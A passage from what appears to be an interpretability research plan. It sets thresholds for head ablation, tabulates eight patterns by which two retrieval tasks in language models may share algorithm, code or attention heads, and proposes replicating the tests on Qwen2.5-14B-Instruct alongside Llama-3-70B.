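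- For the heads, a loss of at least half the accuracy above chance in the other task, with a loss of no more than a tenth for random heads and for recall.

These numbers are arbitrary, but once they are public, any two retrieval tasks can show one of eight patterns.

| Both tasks pass the two-sided test | Code transfers | Both tasks need the same heads | What the tasks share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | algorithm, code and heads |
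| yes | yes | no | algorithm and code |
| yes | no | yes | algorithm and heads |
| yes | no | no | algorithm only |
| no | yes | yes | code and heads, used in different procedures |
| no | yes | no | code only |
| no | no | yes | heads only, perhaps for general copying |
| no | no | no | none of the three |

A finding that two tasks don't share a code counts only if vectors from the destination task itself work at the same place. Before accepting that finding, the researcher should also try a rotation fitted on separate prompts, as with the text and image codes for arithmetic. If ablating the heads damages recall as much as retrieval, the heads may matter for language in general, so the result doesn't support a claim about shared retrieval heads.

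Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would be a suitable second model, because it comes from another family and has already handled belief stories with three characters. The prompts, thresholds and rules for choosing layers would stay the same, but the searches for codes and heads would start again in the new model. If both models showed the same pattern, it would be unlikely to be a quirk of Llama. If the second model passed only the two-sided tests, the evidence would support a common algorithm across the two families, but any evidence of shared codes or heads would apply only to Llama-3-70B.
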